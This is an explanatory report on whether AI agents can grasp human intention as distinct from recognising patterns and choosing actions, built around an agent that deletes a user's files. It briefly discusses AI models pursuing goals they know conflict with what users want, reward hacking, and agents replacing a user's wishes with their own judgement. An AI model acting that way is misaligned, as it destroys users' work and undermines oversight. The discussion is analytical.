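# Whether AI systems can grasp human intention, as distinct from recognising patterns and making decisions

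## The question and the basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems recognise patterns in data and choose actions. People increasingly expect them also to work out what the person giving an instruction is trying to achieve. Researchers disagree about whether current systems can do this, and about whether it is a separate ability from recognising patterns and choosing actions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the example of an AI assistant that deletes all of a user's files when told to "clean up my desktop". The February 2025 version lists this risk under misaligned goals, where the assistant may pursue the wrong objective because it has misunderstood the task. It separately lists execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but makes mistakes in carrying it out, such as giving an incorrect dosage for a medicine.

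The assistant in the example is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending email, as well as answering questions. Suppose the desktop held two hundred items, including screenshots, old installers, several copies of a tax form and a half-finished thesis. The agent had to recognise that one file was an image and another a document, that "desktop" meant the computer screen and not a piece of furniture, and that "clean up" referred to clutter. It had to choose among actions such as moving files into folders, archiving old ones or deleting them. And it had to work out what the user wanted, which was presumably to find things easily without losing any of them.

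An agent can recognise patterns and make decisions well and still fail the user. It might identify all two hundred items correctly and compare its options competently, but measure success by the number of icons left on the screen. Sorting the files takes many steps and leaves perhaps a dozen folders, while deleting them takes one step and leaves nothing. Deletion is the best action by that measure, so the agent decides well in choosing it. The fault lies in the measure, which omits nearly everything the user cared about, including the thesis.

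In everyday speech, the agent failed at decision-making when it destroyed the thesis. Computer scientists usually use the term more narrowly, to mean choosing among actions by their expected results, given some measure of how good each result is. That measure has to come from outside the choosing, and in the desktop case it had to come from the user, who gave only four words. Those words are an underspecified instruction, meaning a request that fits several courses of action the person would not value equally. This user would be pleased with folders, could accept an archive and would be appalled by deletion, but the wording allows all three.

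The empty desktop alone is not enough to tell what went wrong. An agent might delete the thesis because it took the file for a temporary copy, which is a failure of recognition. It might also know what to do but make an error in doing it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes "a handful" of real cases in which an OpenAI model, running without its usual protections, tried to overwrite a setting for a temporary directory and accidentally wiped the user's entire home directory. OpenAI called it an honest mistake. Such an error is not evidence that the model misjudged what the user wanted.

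More troublingly, the agent may have worked out what the user wanted and deleted the files anyway. In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI revised its list of risks, keeping the desktop example but adding misalignment to misunderstanding as a possible cause. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. A propensity is different from an inability, so a misaligned agent may fully understand what the user wants.

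OpenAI has since revised the list. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the October 2026 revision, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the company now groups misaligned goals and execution errors together as failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. That seems right for deciding what a system grasps, since fixing an agent that pursues the wrong goal is quite different from fixing one that pursues the right goal but fails to achieve it.

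A good outcome is hardly better evidence than a bad one of whether an agent understood the user's intention. OpenAI's October 2025 edition includes an example similar to the desktop request, in which a user asks the assistant to clean up their email by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting promotional messages from the last six months. This request is more explicit, since it asks for deletion, but OpenAI still counts it as a violation if the assistant begins without checking first. In the response it approves, the assistant offers to show a list before unsubscribing and to archive the messages so that the user can recover them. The general rule is that when a user's goals are unclear, an agent should minimise the irreversible harm from a possible misunderstanding. The rule is sensible, but an agent could follow it by rote. An agent that always archives and asks before doing anything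 permanent would have saved the thesis without any idea of what a thesis means to the person writing it.

### Models, training and agents

In AI, a model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as a label, a prediction or a piece of text. Programmers write the rules for conventional software, but developers train a model by giving it many examples and letting an algorithm adjust it until its outputs improve. Most current models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training changes the weights when the model makes mistakes. The network learns which features to detect during training, so nobody writes them in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a network for images, in which the first layers may come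 to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these to pick out faces or objects.

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but continuing a text is different from doing what it asks. Given "clean up my desktop", a model trained only to predict text might reasonably continue with "and then my inbox", as if completing a list of chores. Developers therefore train the model further on text in the form of conversations, in which, as OpenAI explains, the model plays only the assistant.

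Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the developers' software rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones, making outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from people's judgements of the answers or, for mathematics or programming, from an automatic check, such as whether the result is correct. In both cases the model adapts to a score that is somebody's attempt to put an intention into numbers. A developer who rewarded a desktop-cleaning agent for removing icons would be making the same error in training that the agent made with the user's files.

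Developers turn a language model into an agent by surrounding it with software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's command line. The model writes a command as text, and the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model ends its turn. In the desktop example, the first command might list the files, and after receiving the list, the model might write a second command that deletes them all. A user can ignore a chatbot's poor answer to a request it misread, but an agent acts on its misreading, and the files may be gone by the time the user sees any text about it.

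Theory of mind, a term from psychology, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. A human assistant uses it on the desktop request almost without noticing, inferring that the user wants order and does not mention the thesis because they believe anyone would know to keep it.

The field's vocabulary already separates these abilities somewhat. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the phrase "powerful pattern recognition and decision-making capabilities" appears under deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Human intentions appear under alignment, which is a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with them. According to that entry, the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The desktop example is an easy case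 because it involves one user with one purpose.

### Two quick answers

Some people immediately answer that AI systems cannot grasp human intention. They say that these systems only match patterns, and that matching patterns is not the same as grasping what someone intends.

There is much truth in the premise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes general-purpose AI systems as programs that "learn patterns from large amounts of data". But this describes how a system acquires its abilities, not what those abilities are. A network trained on labelled photographs develops internal features that detect faces, though nobody defined a face for it. Text is written by people whose purposes help determine what they write next, so a network trained on text may have developed something that tracks those purposes. It may instead have learned simpler regularities that predict text nearly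 as well. Finding out which requires examining the network or its behaviour.

The argument may also rule out human understanding of intention. A human assistant cannot see the user's intention directly either, and must infer it from what the user says and does, and from experience of what people usually want. If inference from regularities disqualifies the machine, it should disqualify the human too. A defender can reply that people bring something more, perhaps their own experience of having aims, or a life shared with those they interpret. That may be so, but the argument then depends on this extra ingredient, and the defender has to explain what it is and why nobody can grasp an intention without it, which saying that the machine "only" recognises patterns does not do.

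Others are just as quick to answer yes, arguing that systems that follow vague requests all day must understand what people want. This view also has a true premise. OpenAI mentions users who paste in only an error message, hoping for an explanation, or code and its failed tests, hoping for a fix. These users haven't stated a request, so an assistant that replies with the explanation or the fix has done more than follow instructions.

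What it has done is less clear. Nearly everyone who pastes in an error message wants the same thing, so an assistant that supplied whatever usually follows such a message would satisfy nearly all of them. OpenAI recommends a default of this kind. Its models should generally assume that users have goals similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being", partly to spare them trivial questions. We would therefore expect success with everyday requests both from a system that works out what a particular person wants and from one that responds to what people who type such things usually want. The two would differ when a user wants something unusual. For example, someone who asks for a tidier desktop may be using it as a to-do list, with urgent files on the left and finished ones on the right, and want only the finished ones gone. Sorting everything into folders would please the average user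 but destroy this user's to-do list.

People also rely on defaults, and understanding often starts with a reasonable guess about the average person. The important question is whether the system gives up that guess when there is evidence that this person differs. A long record of satisfied users is little evidence that it does, since most of them never tested it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. It adds that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, because it can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction. This second limit would also apply to a person in the same position, because skill at interpretation cannot make up for missing evidence.

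Although the dispute is unresolved, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement accompanying the October 2026 revision, says that models need to understand human intentions and values as well as interpret instructions, so that they can use judgement where the instructions run out. The revised text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model may follow instructions only literally, or may privately decide what someone "really" wants and substitute its own judgement for theirs. An agent making the second error, asked to clean up a user's desktop, might notice a neglected thesis, conclude that the user really wants to finish it, and remove the games. Even if it were right about the wish, it would have done something the user had not asked for.

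### The order of the questions

The question is whether an AI system can work out what a person is committed to bringing about and use that to guide its actions, and whether doing so is anything more than recognising patterns and choosing actions well.

Whether AI systems can grasp human intention depends on several smaller questions. Their order matters because people who disagree about the later ones have often answered the earlier ones differently without noticing. The first is what recognising patterns and making decisions consist of, since grasping intention can't be distinguished from them otherwise. The second is what an intention is, and how it differs from a wish or from a consequence that a person merely foresees. The third is what "grasp" means, because the word can cover anything from guessing someone's next click to being guided by their purpose.

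With that settled, the report can turn to how a person or a machine infers an intention from evidence. The evidence may be something the user does, such as dragging three old screenshots to the bin while the agent watches, or something the user says. Inferring a goal from an action differs somewhat from working out what a sentence means. The report then covers how AI systems perform on tests of reasoning about other minds, and whether a system that can state what a user wanted also acts on it. It is then possible to judge the popular picture of AI as advancing in stages from recognition to decisions to understanding, and to say what someone should settle before giving an agent access to their files.

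## Recognising patterns and making decisions

The agent that emptied the desktop chose an action that scored well on a bad measure. Machine learning and decision theory have standard definitions of recognition and decision, and applying them to a single file shows where the agent uses the measure.

### Estimating a probability from examples

Pattern recognition means using regularities learned from data to assign a label, value or continuation to an input. The system estimates P(y|x), the probability of an output y given an input x. For a program that sorts files, x might be a file's name, type, size and date last opened, and y might be "needed" or "unused", where "unused" means that the user has no further use for the file. Training on labelled files raises the probabilities that the model gives to the correct labels. Pre-training a language model works the same way, except that x is the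 text so far, y is the next word or word fragment, and the correct answers come from the text itself.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two routes to this probability. A discriminative model estimates P(y|x) directly. A generative model estimates how often each kind of file looks like this one, P(x|y), and how common each kind is, P(y), then combines the two by Bayes' rule. Suppose 80% of desktop files are unused and the rest are needed, and 45% of the unused files and 20% of the needed ones have gone unopened for the past year. Unused, unopened files then make up 36% of the total (0.8 × 0.45), and needed, unopened files make up 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The recogniser therefore gives an unopened file a 0.9 probability of being unused (36/40).

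Developers have to choose the label. They cannot look up whether a user has any further use for a file, so they would need a stand-in, such as whether the user opened it during the following year. But a scanned birth certificate may go unopened for ten years and still matter a great deal. People's purposes therefore already affect recognition through the choice of labels, and a model can predict a label perfectly even if the label was badly chosen.

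### Weighing the outcomes

Decision-making, in the narrow sense, is choosing the action with the highest expected value. To find the expected value of an action a, one takes each outcome o that might follow, multiplies its probability by its value, and adds up the results:

EV(a) = Σ P(o|a) × V(o)

With the files it is easier to count costs and choose the action with the lowest. Suppose that losing a needed file costs the user 100, in whatever unit measures their annoyance, and that keeping an unused one costs 1. Suppose also that losing a needed file costs only 5 if the user can restore it from a recycle bin. The recogniser's 0.9 then gives these results:

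| Action | Cost if the file is unused (probability 0.9) | Cost if the file is needed (probability 0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Delete permanently | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Delete, with the option to restore | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

The agent should keep the file if there is no recycle bin, since 0.9 is less than 10, and delete it if there is one, since 0.5 is less than 0.9. If L is the loss from a mistaken deletion and K is the loss from mistakenly keeping the file, deletion is better whenever the probability that the file is unused exceeds L/(L + K). With K equal to 1, that threshold is about 99% when L is 100 and about 83% when L is 5. The recogniser's estimate of 90% lies between the two thresholds, so it supports keeping the file in the first case and deleting it in the second.

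The costs depend on the user's purposes, whereas the existence of a recycle bin is a fact about the computer. Someone who needs the file for a talk in five minutes would put the cost of having to restore it well above 5. A better recogniser would not reveal this, because it estimates only how likely the file is to be needed, not how much that matters. A better method of choosing would not reveal it either, because it takes the costs as given. The agent in the original example in effect set the cost of a lost file at zero, so deletion had an expected cost of zero however high a probability the recogniser gave that the user needed the thesis.

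The agent could also ask the user. If the user would rate the harm of an interruption at 0.3 and the answer is reliable, asking beats every row of the table. For a user who hates interruptions and would rate the harm at 2, asking is worse than keeping the file. So the decision to ask also depends on a number that the user must supply or the agent must guess.

### Choosing without doing the sum

Many AI systems choose actions without doing this calculation. They follow a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. Developers might use reinforcement learning to train a network on thousands of simulated desktops, subtracting 100 points for each needed file it deletes and 1 for each unused file it keeps. The trained network would probably leave our file alone. But nobody could find an entry in it that reads "100", because the penalties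 only changed its weights during training.

The difference matters when circumstances change. If the user installs a recycle bin, an agent that does the explicit calculation only has to replace 100 with 5, and its choice reverses immediately. The learned policy will continue to keep the file until the developers retrain it, unless some of the training desktops had bins and the network learned to treat those desktops differently.

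Lake and colleagues describe this as the difference between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning. A model-based system learns what each action leads to and how rewarding the results are, and uses this to plan. A model-free system learns directly what to do. One common model-free method, Q-learning, estimates Q(s,a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The system then picks the action with the highest Q. This resembles the expected-value calculation, except that Q combines the probabilities and rewards into one number, so the rewards can't be changed separately. A model-free system acts fast, however, whereas planning with a complicated model is slow. Lake and colleagues cite evidence that people combine the two.

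A learned policy also inherits any fault in the reward. It may even exhibit reward hacking, scoring well on the measure of a task while defeating the task's purpose. An explicit calculation with the wrong penalties is no better, except that a person can read the penalties and object to them.

### Prediction and models of the world

Lake and colleagues saw these technical differences as part of a larger contrast between two approaches to intelligence. Statistical pattern recognition puts prediction first, and learning means finding features that go with a shared label or value. The other approach puts models of the world first, and a learner builds a model of what causes what, then uses it to explain what happened, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan. They argued that human thought is fundamentally based on building such models, and that the neural networks of the time mostly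 did pattern recognition.

The main example in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* is *Frostbite*, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network called DQN, which combined a pattern recogniser with Q-learning, trained on the equivalent of 924 hours of play and still scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. Later versions reached 96% of the professional's score, but they too needed far more practice than a person. Two of the paper's authors watched experts play for two minutes and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice.

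In addition to the score, Lake and colleagues pointed to new goals that a person could take up at once, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every ice floe exactly once, or beating a friend only narrowly to spare their feelings. DQN could not pursue any of these goals without retraining, because everything it had learned was tied to its only goal, a high score. They concluded that people learn models that they can use for "arbitrary new tasks and goals".

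Language models have blurred the contrast considerably. Their goal is part of the input, x, so a user can change it by typing a different sentence, without any retraining. Language models have also weakened the line between a policy and an explicit calculation. A model can write out the table above, with its probabilities and costs, before it chooses an action. It is then a learned policy that produces a calculation, although it still has to get the costs from the user or guess them.

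The comparison of learning speeds has also changed. One reviewer of the *Frostbite* argument objected that the human player brings years of experience to the game while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, because machines should bring rich prior knowledge to new problems, as people do. A language model starts with a great deal of prior knowledge, but it needed vastly more examples than a person to acquire it, so the claim that people learn more from less data still stands.

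It is harder to say whether language models build models of the world in the paper's full sense. A network that takes up new goals easily might have learned how the world works, or it might have seen so many kinds of request that most new ones resemble an old one. The paper treats neural networks and model-building as compatible. It mentions early networks that behaved as if they had learned a rule for the English past tense, and predicts that later ones might acquire causal reasoning and theory of mind. But even an agent with a good model of the world may misunderstand what a person giving instructions wants. It may know exactly how *Frostbite* works and still misjudge how narrow a win must be to spare a particular friend's feelings.

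### Recognition at work in breast screening

Mammography, or X-ray screening for breast cancer, has some of the best evidence among deployed uses of pattern recognition. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women in a public screening programme either to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each scan, or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also supported the radiologists' decisions.

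An interim safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women in the trial. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports further results from the trial, in which the rates were 6.4 with AI support and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and false positives did not rise significantly.

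These are impressive results for recognition, but finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. Some cancers would never have harmed the patient, and finding them leads only to needless treatment. The panel was therefore encouraged that the extra cancers the radiologists found were mostly small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The number of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, is a more direct measure of whether screening works. The AI-supported group had 12% fewer of them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

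The trial also shows how much the result depends on weighing missed cancers against needless recalls, a judgement that the software's risk score does not supply. In the interim analysis, radiologists using AI recalled 2.2% of women for further tests, or 22 in every 1,000, and found cancer in about six of those 22. If they had considered a needless recall as bad as a missed cancer, they would have recalled far fewer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German screening programme, explains that catching more cancers allows more effective treatment, while false alarms cause anxiety and lead to invasive and costly procedures.

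Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI risk scores for a different decision. The radiologists read the scans without seeing the software's results, and any scan above a set score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. In both studies, people decided what a score should lead to. A screening programme can make that decision once for everybody because it assumes nearly all the women want the same thing. An individual woman may weigh a biopsy against a small risk of cancer differently, and her scan would not show this.

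### Long tasks and freelance projects

No comparable trial isolates decision-making. The nearest evidence comes from long tasks, in which an agent has to choose a long series of actions and also recognise patterns. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. Each agent received the written brief and the necessary files. Three evaluators then compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the work commissioned.

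The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, gives the model's score as 41.3%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. This is very fast progress for a period of about thirteen months.

Passing is also some evidence that agents can fill in what a brief leaves out. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Evaluators therefore judged each piece as a whole, so an agent that passed had met some expectations that nobody wrote down.

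But those were the expectations of a reasonable client in general, and the researchers had made it much easier to find out what a particular client wanted. The professional who had done the job supplied the brief and the files, which ensured that they contained enough information to complete it. The researchers asked about anything unclear or missing. They left out projects that require interaction with the client, such as tutoring. The index therefore does not measure a freelancer's work in finding out what a client means, such as learning that by a "modern logo" the client means the old logo in a new colour.

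The failures are also hard to interpret. In 2025, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. It probably understood the length but could not make a longer video. The categories describe the defects in the work but not their causes, so a low score on the index is weak evidence that an agent misread what the client wanted.

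### Research tasks at OpenAI

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's November 2026 report on how often its agents complete tasks that its researchers give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

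Unlike the freelance briefs, these requests came from people who could still explain what they meant. That makes the figures more relevant to intention, although other factors also affect them. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models may not account for the whole increase. Researchers may have learned which requests an agent is likely to get right, and perhaps how to phrase them, in which case some of the improvement would come from people understanding agents better.

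OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier edition published in September, explains how the company made its first estimates of this kind. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November comparison used an updated method. Leaving out uncertain cases makes the rates cleaner but may remove the very tasks where it was unclear what the researcher wanted. The September edition also reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might correct a programming error or explain what the researcher had originally meant, and the published rates do not separate the two.

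People at OpenAI also still choose the tasks. According to the September edition, they set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of what the agents write. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement. A success rate of 46% means that agents often finish what a researcher has asked for. It does not show how often the request suited the researcher's larger purpose, or whether the agent would have noticed if it did not.

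METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models may have lacked skill at designing evaluations, or they may have misjudged what the researchers would find useful. According to the same article, progress on such tasks is likely slower because reinforcement learning, which has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, where results can be checked automatically, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Training an agent to choose research directions, for example, requires putting a value on each choice, and it may take years to find out whether a direction was any good.

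## What an intention is

An intention is what a person is committed to bringing about, as opposed to what they merely wish for or foresee. The outcome it aims at is the person's goal. Someone sorting a cluttered desktop may intend to find things faster, wish for a newer computer, and foresee that the job will take all afternoon. Only the first is what they are trying to achieve.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention. A person may intend to sort files on Sunday, open a folder with the intention of sorting them, or sort them intentionally rather than by accident. Philosophers disagree about which form explains the others. Elizabeth Anscombe started from what a person is doing now, while Michael Bratman started from plans for the future.

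### Reasons for acting

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Suppose someone asks a user why they deleted a folder. If the user answers "To free some space", they have given a reason, so the deletion was intentional. If they answer "I didn't know I was deleting it", the question doesn't apply, so the deletion wasn't intentional. If they answer "No particular reason", the question still applies, and Anscombe counted idle actions of this kind as intentional too.

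One action usually has many true descriptions, and the person doing it may be aware of only some of them. Suppose a user clicks a mouse and deletes a folder, not realising that it holds the only copy of a chapter. The user clicks the mouse and deletes the folder intentionally, but does not intentionally destroy the chapter. The computer's log would record the deletion accurately without showing which of these the user intended.

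Anscombe's best-known example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house's supply to kill the people living there. He is moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the supply and poisoning the inhabitants. Each description answers "Why?" about the one before it, and the last gives the intention with which he does all the rest. If he merely knows about the poison, and says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, he foresees the poisoning without aiming at it. For Anscombe, that reply does not give the kind of reason that makes an action intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would count the poisoning as intentional, but would not count him as intending it.

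Anscombe also denied that when we call an action intentional, we are referring to some extra feature present when the person acts. If she was right, an observer need not look for something separate hidden in the person's head. She pointed out that a true description of what someone is doing often also describes what they intend, so an observer can frequently recognise the intention by watching.

But an accurate record of behaviour is not a record of intentions. Anscombe imagined a man going round a shop with a shopping list, followed by a detective who writes down everything he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the detective's list differs from what is in the basket, he should correct the list, whereas the shopper should correct the basket to match his. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as Thompson explains in *Intention* (1998). A program that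 predicts a user's next action produces a list like the detective's. If the shopper picks up salted butter by mistake, a perfect prediction includes it, but a helpful assistant would need to know that the shopper's own list had unsalted butter on it.

### Commitments in a plan

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats an intention as typically part of a plan. On this account, people are "planning creatures" who settle in advance what they will do so that they can coordinate their activities over time and with each other. Bratman had already argued, in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), against the common view that to intend something is just to want it and to believe that one's action will bring it about.

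Intentions therefore settle questions that desires leave open. Someone may find sorting old files by year and sorting them by project equally attractive, and simply pick sorting by year. Their desires may not have changed, but they now intend to sort by year. Even a complete list of their likes and dislikes would not reveal this intention.

Intentions also have to be consistent with one another, given what the person believes. Bratman could reasonably want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing he had time for only one, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. So if an assistant concludes that a user intends two things the user knows to be incompatible, it has probably mistaken a wish for an intention.

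Finally, someone who intends to do something has to work out how to do it. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes plans as partial: settling some questions raises others about how to carry out the plan, and the answers can't conflict with the rest of it. A user who merely wishes the desktop were tidy doesn't have to plan for it, but one who intends to sort it on Sunday has to find the time and can't also spend the whole day at the beach.

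But people aren't always committed to doing what they try to do. Bratman imagined someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible, but trying for both improves the chance of hitting one. If the player hits the first target through skill, he hits it intentionally. But Bratman argued that he can't have intended to hit that target in particular, because he was trying just as hard to hit the other, and intending to hit both would be irrational. The player is committed to something less specific than hitting a particular target. An observer who saw only one screen would probably conclude, wrongly, that he intended to hit the target on it.

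### Telling an aim from a side effect

Computer scientists have tried to define exactly how intended results differ from foreseen ones. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To find out whether he intended a result, we ask what he would have done if it had been certain to happen anyway. He would have had no reason to start the fire if he had been certain to get the insurance money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have started it if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

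The same test can be written as an inequality. Let a be what the person did, a′ something else they could have done, U how good the result is for them, and O the outcome in question. The person intended O if, for some alternative a′,

E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, with O as a would have made it)]

where E stands for the expected value, calculated from the person's own beliefs. In words, once O is certain, some alternative is at least as good as what they did.

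Suppose a user sorts their desktop into folders. Being able to find files is worth 10 to them, seeing their wallpaper again is worth 1, and the effort subtracts 3, so sorting is worth 8. If the files were certain to be easy to find anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and the user would not sort, so they intended to make the files easy to find. If only the wallpaper were certain to reappear, doing nothing would be worth 1 and they would still sort, so seeing the wallpaper is a side effect, even though they foresaw it and like it.

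The simple version fails when someone has more than one reason. Suppose that finding files is worth only 5, but the user also has to share their screen in a meeting, and making it presentable is worth another 5. Sorting is still worth 8. If either result alone were certain, doing nothing would be worth 5 and the user would still sort the files, so by the simple test they intended neither result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, solved this problem by testing sets of outcomes. A person intends an outcome if it belongs to a set that passes the test but would fail if anything were removed from it. If both results were certain, doing nothing would be worth 10 and the user would not sort the files, so the pair passes. Adding the wallpaper to the set would make no difference, so the user does not intend it.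 Ward and colleagues adopted the same solution.

We can also apply the test to the AI agent that emptied the desktop, treating the number of icons removed as its U. To see whether it intended to destroy the thesis, we compare what it did with deleting everything except the thesis. If we treat the disappearance of the icon and the loss of the file as separate outcomes, the agent would still score higher by removing the icon even if the loss of the file were guaranteed, so the loss was a side effect. If we treat them as a single outcome, "the thesis is gone", then guaranteeing that outcome would make leaving the thesis alone score just as well as deleting it, so the agent intended to destroy it.

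Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same difficulty in a version of the trolley problem, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and killing him, the person intended only to hit him, but if one variable covers both, the person intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of model, and suggest using a single variable when the person can't even imagine hitting the man without killing him. That seems reasonable for people, since we can ask them what they imagined, but it helps less with an agent whose designers never gave it a concept of a file's contents.

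The two formal definitions differ when luck is involved. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify what the person was trying to affect, then treat the best result the person thought possible as the intended one. They admit this implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, when we would normally say "hopes". Ward and colleagues object to this definition using the example of a program that recommends videos and scores points when the user keeps watching. The program's best outcome is for the user to fall asleep with the app running. Under the earlier definition, the program intends only that outcome, although it can't make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues instead count an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the program believes its choice makes a difference.

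They also offer a version that requires no knowledge of the agent's values. An experimenter makes an outcome certain and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin therefore could not by itself explain why the agent ran to the right.

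This version is easy to misapply because it works only if the experimenter changes the outcome and nothing else, which is hard to do with words. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have helped the model identify what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

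The side-effect test identifies a person's reasons, but not their commitments. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which someone acts, which they distinguish from intentions for the future. If a user has decided to sort their files by year but hasn't started, there is no action to test. The test also uses only beliefs and values, so we need Bratman's account to distinguish this user from one who finds another arrangement equally good and hasn't chosen.

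### What a speaker means

A person who gives an instruction has at least two intentions, one about the task and one about the hearer. The second, called communicative intention, is what the speaker wants the hearer to understand or do through an utterance. The standard account is from Grice's *Meaning* (1957). To mean something, a speaker must intend to produce some effect in an audience, and must intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect.

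Grice arrived at the second condition by comparing two ways of telling a man that his wife is having an affair. One is to show him a photograph of her with her lover. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he had found it by accident, so he doesn't need to recognise that anyone meant to inform him. The other is to draw him a picture of the couple. The drawing proves nothing by itself, and will persuade him only if he realises that the person is trying to tell him something and not just doodling. Grice concluded that only the person with the drawing means something by it.

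An instruction to an assistant is like the drawing. Typing "clean up my desktop" works only because the assistant treats it as an attempt to get the desktop cleaned. Grice limited meaning to the speaker's primary intention. If someone gives a man information to get him to act, the action they hope for is not part of what their words meant. Similarly, if a user wants a clean desktop so that they can find a tax form before a deadline, they meant only that the assistant should tidy up. The assistant might therefore understand the request perfectly and still file the form in a folder where the user won't find it in time.

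### Six things an assistant could follow

An assistant that knows exactly what a user intends may still have reason to do something else. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things AI systems could align with, and notes that people often speak as if they were the same. A single request is enough to show how they differ.

Suppose a user types "delete the files on my desktop that are more than a year old". They want to get rid of old clutter, including photographs of a former partner. The desktop also contains a thesis file they created two years ago and edited yesterday, receipts they don't realise they may need for the tax office, a hospital letter advising a check-up they would rather forget, and records a former tenant needs to reclaim a deposit.

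| Aligned with | The assistant does | With this request, it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user tells it to do | deletes everything over a year old, including the thesis |
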